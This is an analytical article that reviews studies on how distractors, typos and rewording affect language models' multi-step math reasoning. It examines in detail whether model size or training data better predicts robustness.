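The question asks for the number of Meat Markets. The expected answer is 1 rather than 16 because all arithmetic in GSM-DC is modulo 5, which means the solver keeps only the remainder after dividing by 5. Yang and colleagues chose this so that large numbers wouldn't be another source of error.

Next, the program attaches distractors off the path. Some are plain facts, such as the 4 T&T Supermarkets on Engineering Campus. Others depend on quantities already in the graph. For instance, the number of Seafood Supermarkets on Arts Campus equals the sum of all three quantities on the path. Arrows between the path and a distractor always point to the distractor, so no quantity in the solution depends on a distractor.

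Finally, the program turns every arrow into a sentence from a template and shuffles the relevant sentences with the irrelevant ones.

The second kind of distractor is harder to ignore than a neighbor's eggs. A model that calculates whatever it can from the facts it has will reach the Seafood Supermarkets. It has to work backward from the question to determine that it doesn't need them.

Each prompt also gave the models a good deal of help by explaining the modular arithmetic, showing five solved problems and including a background passage that listed which quantities can depend on which.

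### Three scores

Yang and colleagues score each solution in three ways, each of them pass or fail:

- Step accuracy requires every equation to be arithmetically correct and to use only quantities that the model has already defined.
- Path accuracy requires every needed dependency and no unneeded quantity, whether or not the arithmetic is right.
- Answer accuracy requires only the correct final answer.

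One printed example shows the difference between the first two measures. GPT-4o-mini picks out exactly the right quantities but calculates 3 − 4 as 0, when the correct answer modulo 5 is 4, so it passes on path but fails on step and answer. Yang and colleagues note that noise did not cause this mistake.

The same example raises a small doubt about the step count. Its heading lists two operations, but the reference solution defines four quantities. Either the heading is wrong or steps were counted less strictly than the description of the method suggests.

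### Results at two to five steps

Yang and colleagues tested Grok-3-Beta, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and three Llama models with 70, 8 and 1 billion parameters. The problems needed two to five steps and contained 1 to 15 distractors, with 100 problems for each combination. This design suits the question far better than 56 problems of mixed length. Accuracy fell in all six models as the number of distractors rose.

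The two smallest models provide little evidence about whether noise does more harm when a problem needs more steps, because they could barely do the task. Step accuracy stayed below 20% for Llama 3.1 8B and below 10% for Llama 3.2 1B in every condition, so it couldn't fall much further on the longer problems.

For two of the stronger models, Yang and colleagues give exact figures for five-step problems. The last three columns here follow from those figures:

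| Model | Step accuracy, 1 distractor | Step accuracy, 15 distractors | Points lost | Share of correct solutions lost | Growth in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-Beta | 43% | 19% | 24 | 56% | 1.42 times |
| GPT-4.1 | 26% | 2% | 24 | 92% | 1.32 times |

With 100 problems in each cell, the 95% margins of error on these two falls are about 12 and 9 points, so neither is due to chance. Yang and colleagues call GPT-4.1's decline "even steeper" than Grok's, but that depends on the measure. Both models lost the same number of percentage points. GPT-4.1 lost a far larger share of its correct solutions, but its error rate, the measure used in Yang and colleagues' power law, grew by a smaller factor than Grok's.

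The prompting experiment also had no clean condition, so the falls are measured from one distractor rather than none. Even one distractor can lower accuracy substantially. On GSM-IC, a single added sentence took Codex from 95% to 72%. The figures above therefore understate the effect of steps if the first distractor hurts long problems more than short ones, and overstate it if the first distractor hurts short problems more.

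The finding is a little more credible because one feature of the design works against it. Fifteen distractors outnumber the relevant quantities by more than seven to one in a two-step problem, but only by three to one in a five-step problem. If the proportion of noise were what mattered, performance should have dropped more on the short problems.

### Checking the power law

Yang and colleagues summarize the effect of steps with a formula. If *E* is the error rate, *m* the number of distractors and *δ* (delta) a number that depends on how many steps the problem needs, then roughly

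*E* ∝ *m*^*δ*

Doubling the number of distractors multiplies the error rate by 2^*δ*. For Grok-3-Beta, the paper estimates *δ* at about 0.11 for two-step problems and 0.49 for five-step problems. Each doubling would then raise the error rate by 8% of its value on two-step problems and by 40% on five-step problems. These estimates are the paper's only numerical evidence that the effect of noise grows with the number of steps.

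The exponent of 0.49 does not fit the step accuracies they report. At five steps, Grok's error rate rose from 57% with one distractor to 81% with fifteen. The exponent that connects those two points is

*δ* = ln(0.81 / 0.57) / ln(15 / 1) = 0.13

An exponent of 0.49 would multiply the error rate by 3.8 between one distractor and fifteen. A starting rate of 57% would rise to 215%.

Fitting all the points instead of just the two endpoints could shift the curve, but not far enough. The usual way to fit a power law is to draw the best straight line through the data on logarithmic axes. As long as Grok's error rate stayed between 57% and 81% at the intermediate doses, that line can't be steeper than about 0.19, however the points are arranged.

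Yang and colleagues don't describe how they fitted the exponent of 0.49, which of the three scores they used or how well the curve matched the data. At least two calculations give a similar value, though we can only guess whether they used either. One uses the odds of an error (the error rate divided by the accuracy) instead of the error rate, which gives 0.43 from the same endpoints. Another uses answer accuracy. If wrong answers rose from 12% to 45%, for example, the exponent would be 0.49, and a rise of that size fits within the range of answer scores they plot for Grok.

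A power law is a poor choice for modeling an error rate, because an error rate can't exceed 100%. The higher a model's error rate is with one distractor, the less it can multiply, and models start with high error rates on long problems. That's why GPT-4.1, which ended up getting almost every answer wrong, has an exponent of only 0.10.

The broader claim can hold without the formula. Grok's plotted step accuracy peaks at about 80%, presumably on two-step problems with one distractor. If the exponent of 0.11 is right for those problems, Grok's error rate rose from about 20% to 27%, a loss of 7 points. If 0.11 describes the odds instead, the loss was 5 points. Either loss is much smaller than the 24 points Grok lost at five steps. In relative terms, it lost under 10% of its correct solutions in the first case and 56% at five steps. The exponents, however, would be nearly the same, at 0.11 and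 0.13, if both described the error rate. This reconstruction points in the direction Yang and colleagues describe, but it deserves less trust than the two measured falls because it relies on a number whose origin is unclear.

They also conclude from the fit that the number of steps sets the exponent, while a model's capacity sets how many errors it makes to begin with. The endpoints for Grok and GPT-4.1 give similar exponents, but two models are very few to support a rule like that, and neither has a published size.

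### Why the strict score falls further

Step accuracy counts a solution as correct only if every step is correct, and that alone makes long problems look more fragile. Suppose noise raises the chance of a mistake at each step from 5% to 10%, regardless of the problem's length. The share of flawless solutions then falls from 90% to 81% on two-step problems and from 77% to 59% on five-step problems, so the loss doubles from 9 points to 18.

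This loss is real for anyone who needs a complete and correct derivation. But it may occur only because a longer problem has more steps where an error can lower the score, not because noise disrupts the model's reasoning more.

Answer accuracy fell much less than step accuracy. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the strict format that models pick up from the five solved examples. The format would explain why a program can reliably find the answer in the output, but not why the answer is so often right when the steps are wrong.

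Guessing explains only part of the gap between answer accuracy and step accuracy. Arithmetic modulo 5 has five possible answers, so a blind guess is right 20% of the time. With five steps and fifteen distractors, 19 of Grok's 100 solutions passed on step accuracy. If Grok had guessed on the other 81, about 16 would have been right by luck, for a total of about 35 correct answers. But its answer accuracy stayed above 50% in every condition, so solutions that failed the step test reached the right answer at least 15 more times than expected from guessing.

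One likely flaw is a harmless detour. A model that correctly works out the number of Seafood Supermarkets, doesn't use it, and then gives the right number of Meat Markets fails path accuracy because its solution includes an unneeded quantity. By the written definition, it could still pass step accuracy. But Yang and colleagues describe path accuracy as the looser version of step accuracy, which implies that a detour fails both, even when all the calculations and the final answer are correct.

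More distractors create more possible detours, so a falling step score could partly reflect unnecessary work by the models. The best check would be whether answer accuracy also falls faster at five steps than at two as distractors are added. Yang and colleagues plot answer accuracy for each number of steps but don't give the numbers, and they don't separate step score from answer accuracy in their argument about steps.

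The other missing comparison is with clean problems. An experiment that trained a small Llama model on noise-free examples did include them, and there noise reduced accuracy less on the longest problems. Step accuracy fell from 82% to 36% on problems of up to 15 steps, and from 17% to 13% on problems of 16 to 22 steps. Accuracy on the longer problems had less room to fall because it was already low, but the relative drop was also smaller, at 23% against 56%.

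### 128 steps, or 128 distractors

*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, November 2026) reports results for sixteen open models, with up to 27 billion parameters, on simple logic problems with far more than five steps. The model receives a list of rules such as "If X0 then X1" and "If X1 then X2", with random strings in place of the names, and a statement that X0 holds. It must then judge whether the last item in the chain is true, answering True, False or Indeterminate.

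In the first part, the chain grows from 1 to 128 rules with no noise. In the second, the chain stays at 4 rules and the number of irrelevant rules grows from 1 to 128. Each condition has 20 trials.

Long chains without distractors caused little trouble. At 128 steps, fourteen of the sixteen models still scored at least 95%, and the other two, both DeepSeek-R1 models, scored 85% and 70%. Adding distractors to a four-step chain hurt more models. Seven fell below 95% at some point as the number of distractors rose to 128. The lowest score was 65%, for the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 at 64 distractors, where testing of that model stopped. The scores are rough because each comes from only 20 trials. A score of 95% means one error, and its 95% interval runs from 76% to 99%.

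Yang and colleagues' claim is about long chains with noise, which neither Islam and colleagues nor Mirzadeh and colleagues tested. Islam and colleagues tested short chains with and without noise, but long chains only without it. A chain 25 times as long as the longest problem in the GSM-DC prompting test barely hurt most models' performance, which at first seems to count against the view that steps matter. But a model could solve 128 clean steps, ignore 128 distractors on a four-step chain and still fail on 128 steps with 128 distractors.

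It isn't clear that the models followed 128 steps, either. The correct answer in both parts is always True, so a model that always answered True would get a perfect score. Islam and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and a third part of their benchmark shows that it matters. In that part, they added a rule that contradicted the chain and counted Indeterminate as correct. The seven instruction-tuned models (chat models without reasoning training) had all scored 100% on the 128-step chains, but here they almost never answered Indeterminate and mostly answered True.

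The models were also limited to 128 tokens for the whole reply, too few to write out 128 steps, so they must have reached True some other way. They may have followed the chain internally, or noticed that every rule led to another and that nothing in the prompt contradicted this. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the seven, dropped to 90% with 32 distractors, so they weren't answering True blindly. But a perfect score on a chain like this is weak evidence that a model can carry out a 128-step calculation, where each number depends on getting the last one right.

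The distractors are also easier to ignore than those in GSM-DC. Each is a rule about items unrelated to the chain, such as "If Y0 then Y1", and it never applies because the prompt never states that Y0 holds. A model can start from X0, follow the only rule that applies, and repeat. In GSM-DC, many distractors depend on quantities the model has just calculated, so a model that works forward will reach them. The two benchmarks' results therefore conflict less than they appear to. Islam and colleagues show that many required steps need not cause errors when each step has only one possible continuation, while Yang and colleagues tested problems in which there are several.

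### The bend in the curve

How accuracy without noise changes with the number of steps may explain part of the pattern. *GSM-∞* (Zhou, 2025) is a benchmark of generated math problems that varies both reasoning complexity and context length. Accuracy on it declines along an S-shaped curve as complexity rises, staying high at first, then dropping quickly and leveling off near the bottom.

On a curve like that, noise equivalent to a fixed number of extra steps lowers accuracy by different amounts depending on how many steps the problem has. Suppose a model's accuracy on problems with *n* steps is 1 / (1 + e^((*n* − 10)/2)), so that it solves half of ten-step problems, and that noise always has the same effect as two extra steps.

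| Required steps | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy | Absolute loss | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 95% | 3 points | 3% |
| 10 | 50% | 27% | 23 points | 46% |
| 18 | 1.8% | 0.7% | 1 point | 63% |

As the number of steps increases, absolute loss rises and then falls, while relative loss keeps rising. Noise therefore appears to do far more harm at ten steps than at two, but less at eighteen than at ten if the loss is measured in points.

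Grok's results on GSM-DC look like the upper part of this curve. On two-step problems it was near the top, where noise lowers the score only a little. On five-step problems it had already dropped to 43% with one distractor, about where the curve is steepest. Most of the models that Islam and colleagues tested stayed on the flat top even at 128 steps, because the task was so regular. If this explanation is right, five steps was long for Grok-3-Beta with modular arithmetic and a strict score, but it isn't long in general. A model that solves those problems easily should lose about as little on them as Grok did at two steps.

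The small Llama model fits the curve only partly. Its absolute loss shrank on the longest problems, as the curve predicts, but its relative loss also shrank when it should have grown. Those problems were longer than any in its training data, which may have caused failures of a different kind. A better test would measure one model's clean accuracy at lengths on both sides of the bend, then add the same distractors at each length and score both the final answer and the steps.

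## The case that larger models lose less, for some kinds of noise

A larger model can usually solve longer problems before its accuracy starts to fall, so it might also tolerate more noise. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal reported in 2026 that size protects models against some kinds of noise more than others. Larger models coped much better with a wrong calculation in a partial solution, but hardly any better with useless extra steps. The thirteen models they tested come from seven developers, so the results need checking against experiments that compare large and small models of the same family.

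### Thirteen models and five corruptions

For every kind of corruption, each model finished a separate random set of 100 partial GSM8K solutions, once intact and once corrupted. Simple rules produced the wrong calculations, false opinions and skipped steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the thirteen models tested, wrote the unit changes and extra steps.

For each corruption, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal plotted robustness (noisy accuracy divided by clean accuracy) against the logarithm of model size and fitted a straight line. The slope is the change in robustness for every tenfold increase in size, so a slope of 0.194 means a model ten times larger keeps an extra 19% of the answers it gets right without noise. The last two columns of the table show the average absolute losses of the smallest and largest models.

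| Corruption | Slope per tenfold increase in size | Mean loss, five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters | Mean loss, eight models above 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 0.194 | 40.6 points | 3.9 points |
| Change of unit | 0.065 | 15.4 points | 4.4 points |
| Skipped steps | 0.031 | 5.6 points | 0.1 points |
| False opinion | 0.026 | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |
| Extra steps | 0.006 | 1.0 points | 0.0 points |

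The models differed most when the input contained wrong calculations. Mistral's small model, Ministral 3B, fell 58 points, from 80% to 22%, and Gemma 3 4B fell 56 points, from 95% to 39%. Alibaba's Qwen3 235B lost only 3 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each scored one point higher with the errors than without them.

The paper marks some losses as statistically significant but doesn't name the test. The marks can't show whether each model's own loss is significant, because GPT-4o-mini's fall from 100% to 96% with extra steps is marked, while Llama 3.1 8B's fall from 96% to 61% with wrong calculations is not. With 100 problems, the 95% margin of error on Llama's 35-point loss is about 10 points, so chance can't explain it, while GPT-4o-mini's 4-point loss is borderline.

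### Why wrong calculations separate the models

In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, gets 42 more from a friend and then gives away half. The corrupted solution contains the error 42 + 14 = 54. GPT-4o-mini halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. In another problem, the corrupted solution contains the error 40 − 7 = 89. Gemini 3 Flash labelled this a typo, used 33 and got the right answer. Mistral Large also got the right answer. It introduced its work as a review of the partial solution for mistakes, but recalculated everything without identifying the wrong line.

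GPT-4o-mini can surely add 42 and 14, since it finished 98% of the clean solutions. It made the mistake because it used the sum it was given without checking it. So the ability to check work seems to grow with size more than arithmetic ability does. Developers can also train a model to check its work, which makes the result harder to attribute to size. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of training from that of size.

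Even the small models lost only about one point on average when extra steps were added, so larger models had little room to do better. The researchers conclude that the ability to filter out irrelevant information appears even in small models. But their test was very easy. In their example, Rachel is 4 years older than Leah, and their ages add up to 34. The padded solution mentions Rachel's favorite number and birth year, but it also includes every step of the correct solution, including the sentence that gives her age as 19. The model only has to copy the answer. A near-zero slope on such a test doesn't show that small and large models are equally good at ignoring a distractor in a question they still have to solve.

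Some of the false-opinion prompts also contained the correct answer. One states that Roger has 14 − 12 = 2 more pieces of candy, then adds that the problem's author thinks the result is 4. Ministral 3B answered 4. Another prompt, about a person who does 30 squats and adds 5 each day, gives the correct answer, 45, followed by the author's supposed belief that 40 + 5 = 4. Ministral 8B answered 60 because it treated the daily increase as itself growing by 5, not because it adopted the false sum.

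When steps were missing, the prompt ended with "Therefore, the answer is:", which invites an immediate reply. Claude Haiku 4.5 worked through the missing steps anyway, while Ministral 3B guessed that Rachel was 17. The slope here depends almost entirely on Ministral 3B and Ministral 8B. It drops from 0.031 to 0.004 without them, so it may reflect how Mistral trained its small models as much as their size.

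The loss from changes of unit shrank moderately with model size, but even the largest models were affected. GPT-5.2 lost 8 points and Qwen3 235B lost 7. Some of these losses may not reflect real mistakes. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal note that many questions, such as "How long will it take?", don't specify a unit, so a model of any size can get no credit for a correct answer in seconds if the reference answer is in hours. Other mistakes were real. When asked how many minutes David needs to wash 64 windows, GPT-4o-mini answered 9,600, the number of seconds, instead of 160.

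### A jump between two groups

The straight line for wrong calculations spans a gap in model size. Five models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the other eight have at least 109 billion. The slope therefore mostly measures the difference between these two groups.

Among the five small models, robustness rises from 0.28 at 3 billion parameters to about 0.7 at 8 billion, a slope of roughly 1 per tenfold increase in size, but among the eight large ones the slope is only about 0.01. Robustness to wrong calculations therefore seems to rise steeply at small sizes and then level off near its maximum between 8 and 109 billion parameters. A straight line describes this poorly. It passes 1.0 at about a trillion parameters, which would mean that models above that size do better with errors than without them.

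This shape makes the guessed sizes of the closed models less of a problem, because the guesses of 500 billion to 2 trillion parameters could be badly wrong without moving any of those models into the small group. Leaving out all five closed models raises the slope from 0.194 to 0.24, so the guesses didn't create the trend.

The choice between total and active parameters matters more. The four large open models are all mixture-of-experts models, with 17 to 41 billion active parameters. For the eight open models, the slope is 0.24 by total parameters and 0.59 by active parameters. Size helps by either count, but predictions for a new model could differ widely depending on which count is used. The small open models are all dense, so comparing small and large open models also means comparing dense and mixture-of-experts designs.

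It mixes model families too. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal call their method a fixed-effects regression, which usually means comparing members of the same group, such as models from one developer. But an ordinary straight line through all thirteen models reproduces all five published slopes to three decimal places. The slopes therefore include any differences in data and training between developers. (The match also requires ratios above 1, so the cap in their tables did not affect the slopes.)

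The closest thing to a family in their data is the three Mistral models:

| Model | Total parameters | Clean accuracy, wrong-calculation test | Loss, wrong calculation | Loss, change of unit | Loss, skipped steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 3 billion | 80% | 58 points | 33 points | 15 points |
| Ministral 8B | 8 billion | 98% | 29 points | 6 points | 10 points |
| Mistral Large | 675 billion | 97% | 8 points | 1 point | 0 points |

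Ministral 8B and Mistral Large performed about equally well on clean solutions, but wrong calculations reduced the smaller model's performance by more than three times as much. So the larger model's advantage isn't just due to better performance on the original task.

*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) provides a more controlled comparison of noise in the solution. It includes several sizes of R1-Distill-Qwen, which DeepSeek made by training Qwen models on the written reasoning of its larger model, R1. The experiment interrupted each model's reasoning on math problems and inserted random characters. When the characters were inserted 70% of the way through, robustness was 0.89 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.995 for the 14-billion one. Here too, the gains stopped at larger sizes, as the 32-billion model did no better than the 14-billion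 one, scoring between 0.98 and 0.99 at the points where both have results.

### Irrelevant sentences in the question

None of these experiments put the noise in the question, where users' typos and stray details usually appear. Xu, Uemura and colleagues (2026) tested noise there in *MGSM-Pro*, using 248 grade-school math problems in nine languages, including English, Chinese, Yoruba and Twi. They made five versions of each problem with new names, new numbers or both, and then added an irrelevant sentence. One problem is about Janet, who sells the eggs her ducks lay, and they added that her uncle brings her 41 apples every week.

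New numbers change the correct answer, so they don't count as input noise. The best test of noise compares problems that have new names with the same kind of problems plus an irrelevant sentence. For OpenAI's two open models, GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, the results were:

| Model | English, names changed | English, with irrelevant sentence | Loss in English | Mean loss in nine languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
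| GPT-OSS 20B | 94.9% | 87.7% | 7.2 points | 8.2 points |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 96.2% | 93.9% | 2.3 points | 3.8 points |

In English, the two models scored within about a point of each other before the sentence was added, but the smaller one then lost three times as much. Each score covers 1,240 questions, which are five versions of the same 248 problems. If all the answers were independent, the 4.9-point gap between the two losses would have a margin of error of about 3 points. That margin is only approximate because the versions share problems. The smaller model also lost more in English when the numbers were changed as well as the sentence added, by 9.3 points compared with 1.4.

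This is good evidence that the larger of two similar models can be better at ignoring a distractor. It is less clear what "larger" means here, because both are mixture-of-experts models. The 120B model has about six times as many total parameters as the smaller one, but only about 5.1 billion active parameters compared with 3.6 billion. It is also unclear whether the benefit continues at larger sizes, since DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion total parameters, lost 2.3 points in English, the same as GPT-OSS 120B.

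Xu and colleagues conclude that size does not correlate with robustness, because Gemma and GPT-OSS showed opposite trends on the hardest version of their problems, which combines new names, new numbers and an irrelevant sentence. They write that Gemma 3's relative loss grows with model size, but by the scores in their own ranking of the models, it fell from 34% to 24%. The 4-, 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions lost 16.8, 16.9 and 17.0 points, while their clean scores rose from 48.9% to 71.6%.

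Gemma 2 is a better example of a larger model doing worse. Its 27-billion-parameter version lost 27.6 points and its 9-billion-parameter version lost 22.9, relative losses of 45% and 43%. But the irrelevant sentence may have contributed little to the larger model's greater loss. For Gemma 3 27B, new numbers alone lowered accuracy by 12.4 points, and adding the sentence lowered it by another 4.5. A model might do worse with new numbers because it memorized the original problems from its training data, and a larger model may have memorized more of them. If Gemma 2 follows the same pattern, its result mainly reflects memorization.

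### Typos and rewording

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, compared three model sizes in each of three families. Their program imitates human typing by drawing wrong letters from neighboring keys on each language's keyboard, making more errors in longer words, and swapping adjacent letters only when different hands type them. It leaves numbers alone, so a typo can't change the arithmetic.

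They averaged the results over five tasks, including math problems, translation and multiple-choice questions, with typos in 10% of the words. They give noisy scores and relative losses, from which the absolute losses follow:

| Family | Sizes, in billions of parameters | Relative loss | Absolute loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1, 4, 12 | 9.9%, 5.7%, 3.7% | 2.4, 2.9, 2.3 |
| OLMo 2 | 1, 7, 13 | 9.5%, 7.9%, 4.3% | 1.7, 2.5, 1.7 |
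| Qwen3 | 1.7, 4, 8 | 5.7%, 8.2%, 5.7% | 1.7, 4.0, 2.9 |

Relative loss fell steadily with size in Gemma and OLMo but not in Qwen. Absolute loss didn't fall steadily in any family. The largest Gemma and OLMo models lost almost exactly as many points as the smallest, but their relative loss was smaller because they started with higher scores. This fits Yang and colleagues' suggestion that a model's capacity mainly determines how many errors it makes before noise increases.

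Both measures are valid, but they suit different purposes. Someone choosing a model for noisy input will usually want the highest accuracy on that input, and the larger models had it in every family. The share of correct answers that stay correct once typos are added is a more direct measure of how well a model handles typos. That share was higher for the larger models in two of the three families.

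The averages also combine tasks that typos harm to very different degrees. Zhao and colleagues found that typos hurt math problems much more than judging whether one sentence follows from another, which was fairly robust. They then tested Qwen3 on 60 problems from the AIME, a difficult American high-school math competition, in five languages. They report that the 8-billion-parameter model held up better than the smaller ones, though it also lost accuracy as typos increased. With only 60 problems, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 13 points in each language, so only large differences between the models are informative.

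Typos also hurt much larger models. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), swapping letters lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy by 13 points on a sample of 100 GSM8K problems. On a Chinese elementary-school test, keyboard errors lowered its accuracy from 94% to 64%, but it scored 95% with filler words added. A model can therefore be large enough to ignore filler words but still lose accuracy to typos, because only typos damage the information it needs.

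Rewording a problem does less harm, and size seems to help up to a point. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) compares models on math problems before and after rewording. Models with fewer than 2 billion parameters deteriorated sharply, and one 1.5-billion model from Nvidia lost 11.5%. Models of 4 to 15 billion did better but still lost a substantial amount. Losses were between 1% and 5% at 30 to 32 billion, and going up to 70 billion brought little further improvement. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal tested no models between 8 and 109 billion, a range that includes the larger models here. In both studies, added size helped small models more than large ones, but the noise and the models differ too much to conclude that the gains level off at 30 billion in both.

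The small differences among large models help explain why earlier experiments seemed to disagree about the effect of size. Chatziveroglou and colleagues found little difference between Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters and a bigger improvement at 405 billion, once the irrelevant documents are left out. Islam and colleagues found no consistent benefit from size in their logic problems, where most models already scored near the maximum. A comparison can easily miss an effect of size when the models are all close in size or all score near the maximum.

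### Changed problems and missing facts

*Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (Srivastava, Cao and Wang, 2025) compares model sizes within two families on GSM-Plus, a benchmark that changes GSM8K problems in eight ways. Some changes replace or reformat numbers. Others add a calculation, reverse the problem so that it asks for a quantity the original gave, reword it or insert a distractor. Problems in the last category, labelled critical thinking, lack a fact needed to solve them, and the right response is to notice this instead of calculating an answer.

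| Model | GSM8K | GSM-Plus, all eight changes | Absolute loss | Whole numbers turned into decimals or fractions | Reversed problems | Missing fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 84.7% | 68.3% | 16.4 points | 75.8% | 72.0% | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 95.4% | 82.7% | 12.7 points | 90.7% | 87.1% | 37.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 67.1% | 16.4 points | 70.6% | 68.3% | 32.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.1% | 83.7% | 11.4 points | 88.6% | 85.0% | 54.8% |

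The larger model lost less in both families, in both absolute and relative terms. The relative loss fell from 19% to 13% for Qwen and from 20% to 12% for Llama. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that larger models are inherently more robust, but that size does not fully solve the problems that require critical thinking.

Scores for missing facts are low even for the larger models. Llama 3.1 70B failed on 45% of these problems, and Qwen2.5 32B on 63%. But size made the most difference in this category, where the larger models scored 21 and 22 points higher than the smaller ones, compared with 15 to 18 points in the other two categories in the table. Noticing a missing fact, like noticing a wrong calculation, requires a model to question what the prompt contains before continuing.

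This category makes up an eighth of the GSM-Plus score but accounts for over half of the 16.4 points that Qwen2.5 3B lost. Without it, the small and large Qwen models lose 8.9 and 6.2 points, and the small and large Llama models lose 11.5 and 7.3. The larger model in each pair still loses less, but only by about 3 or 4 points.

Only two of the eight changes in GSM-Plus, rewording and distractors, are sure to leave the correct answer the same. GSM-Plus therefore mostly measures the ability to solve related but different problems, some of them harder than the originals. A larger model would likely do better at these even if it were no better at ignoring noise. Qwen2.5 3B scored 84.1% on reworded problems, almost the same as on GSM8K, and 71.8% on problems with distractors.

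Srivastava and colleagues also tested compressed models, which separates the number of parameters from the memory they take up. Storing Qwen2.5 32B's parameters with 8 bits each raised its loss only from 12.7 to 13.0 points. Pruning Llama 3.1 8B by setting two of every four weights to zero was much more harmful. The pruned model's absolute loss was nearly unchanged at 16.7 points, but its clean accuracy fell to 52%, so its relative loss rose from 20% to 32%. Pruning damages a network that learned to use all of its weights, so a pruned model isn't equivalent to a smaller model trained from the start.

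### Deliberate attacks

Random typos and fixed distractors are the same for every model. An adversarial attack searches for changes that make one particular model fail, so a larger model may face noise better suited to its weaknesses. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested such attacks over a far wider range of model sizes than any of the reasoning experiments, using Pythia models with 7.6 million to 12 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion.

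Most of these models were trained to classify text, for example to decide whether an email is spam or a movie review is positive. The attacks added a short string of tokens to the text. The measure was the share of initially correct classifications that became wrong after the attack, which is close to relative loss. The small and large classifiers had similar clean accuracy on most tasks, so differences in basic ability matter less here than in math.

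Larger models were often more robust, but not consistently. On movie reviews, an attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model more than fifty times larger than another was easier to fool. Size made no visible difference when the task was comparing the lengths of two words. The Qwen2.5 models also showed no consistent trend, but they covered a narrower range of sizes.

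These are single judgments with no chain of calculations to disrupt, so they can't show how size affects multi-step reasoning under attack. They do show that a strong benefit from size on one task doesn't guarantee any benefit on another, even within one model family and with the same kind of noise. The strength of the attack also matters. In *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which concerns attempts to get around models' safety training, larger Qwen2.5 models resisted attacks that needed a lot of computation but were nearly as vulnerable as small ones to those that needed little.

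Size made a more consistent difference once Howe and colleagues trained the models on examples of the attacks. Larger models became more robust after seeing the same number of examples, and they were often better at resisting a kind of attack they had not trained on. But larger models use more computation per example, and for the same amount of computation, the smaller models gained more robustness.

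## The case that training matters more than size

When Howe and colleagues trained classifiers on examples of the attacks, both small and large models became more robust. That fits the last of the four positions, that the number of parameters limits what a model can learn, but its training data determines whether it learns to ignore useless text. Math problems written for teaching or testing usually contain only the facts needed to solve them, so a model can train on thousands of them without ever having to ignore a number.

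Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested this as a likely reason a useless clause lowered scores so much in their tests. They noticed that models tend to turn statements into operations, for instance by multiplying whenever a problem mentions a discount. They also doubted that further training could easily fix this, but the remedy they tested was putting worked examples in the prompt. Adding eight solved versions of the same question, all without the useless clause, barely changed some models' scores and raised others a good deal.

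### How a model learns to use every number

Suppose Manuel opens a savings account with $177 and wants to have $500 in 19 weeks. He must save (500 − 177) / 19 = $17 a week. A model could learn to solve problems like this in two ways. It could work out what quantity to find and pick the numbers needed to find it, or it could look for a plausible calculation that uses all the numbers. If every training problem contains only needed numbers, both methods give the right answer every time. Training makes correct solutions more probable, so nothing in it favors the first method over the second. The second may even be easier to learn, because an unused number is a reliable sign that the solution isn't finished.

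The methods give different answers when the problem also mentions that Manuel can withdraw money every 2 months. In an example from *Cutting Through the Noise* (Anantheswaran, Gupta and colleagues, 2024), a model converts the 2 months to 8 weeks, divides the missing $323 by 8 instead of 19, and answers $40.37. If the training data had included such sentences, with solutions that left them out, using the extra number would have produced wrong answers during training, and training would have weakened the habit.

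Even a very small model can learn to ignore unneeded numbers. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-2 with about 100 million parameters from scratch on computer-generated problems. The problems included unneeded quantities, but the training solutions calculated only the needed ones. The model solved 99% of new problems of the same kind, and its correct solutions contained almost no unneeded calculations, even on problems longer than any it had trained on.

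Ye and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read the model's internal state. Before the model started writing its answer, the classifiers could usually identify which quantities the answer needed. When the model calculated an unnecessary quantity, its internal state had usually already encoded that quantity as needed.

GPT-4, a far larger model, could not reliably solve the harder problems of this kind from a few worked examples, and it also calculated unneeded quantities. The comparison favors the small model, which had trained only on such problems. Ye and colleagues also didn't train a second model on problems without unneeded quantities, so their result shows that the right data can teach a small model to skip those quantities, but doesn't show whether ordinary data could do the same.

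### One model trained with and without distractors

Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on 30,000 GSM-DC problems of up to 15 steps, with no distractors or with light, medium, hard or mixed amounts. On five-step problems, "light" means at most one distractor, "medium" two or three, and "hard" four or more. The table shows step accuracy, the strict score that requires every equation to be right.

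| Distractors in training | Clean, up to 15 steps | Noisy, up to 15 steps | Clean, 16 to 22 steps | Noisy, 16 to 22 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 35.9% | 17.1% | 13.2% |
| Light | 67.3% | 64.8% | 7.1% | 6.9% |
| Medium | 69.4% | 65.8% | 10.0% | 7.2% |
| Hard | 82.3% | 78.0% | 19.9% | 18.6% |
| Mixed | 78.1% | 73.2% | 15.6% | 15.3% |

On problems within the trained lengths, noise lowered the clean-trained model's score by 46 points and the hard-trained model's by 4. The two models have the same number of parameters, and their scores without noise were nearly equal. This comparison therefore isolates the effect of training better than any comparison between models of different sizes isolates the effect of size.

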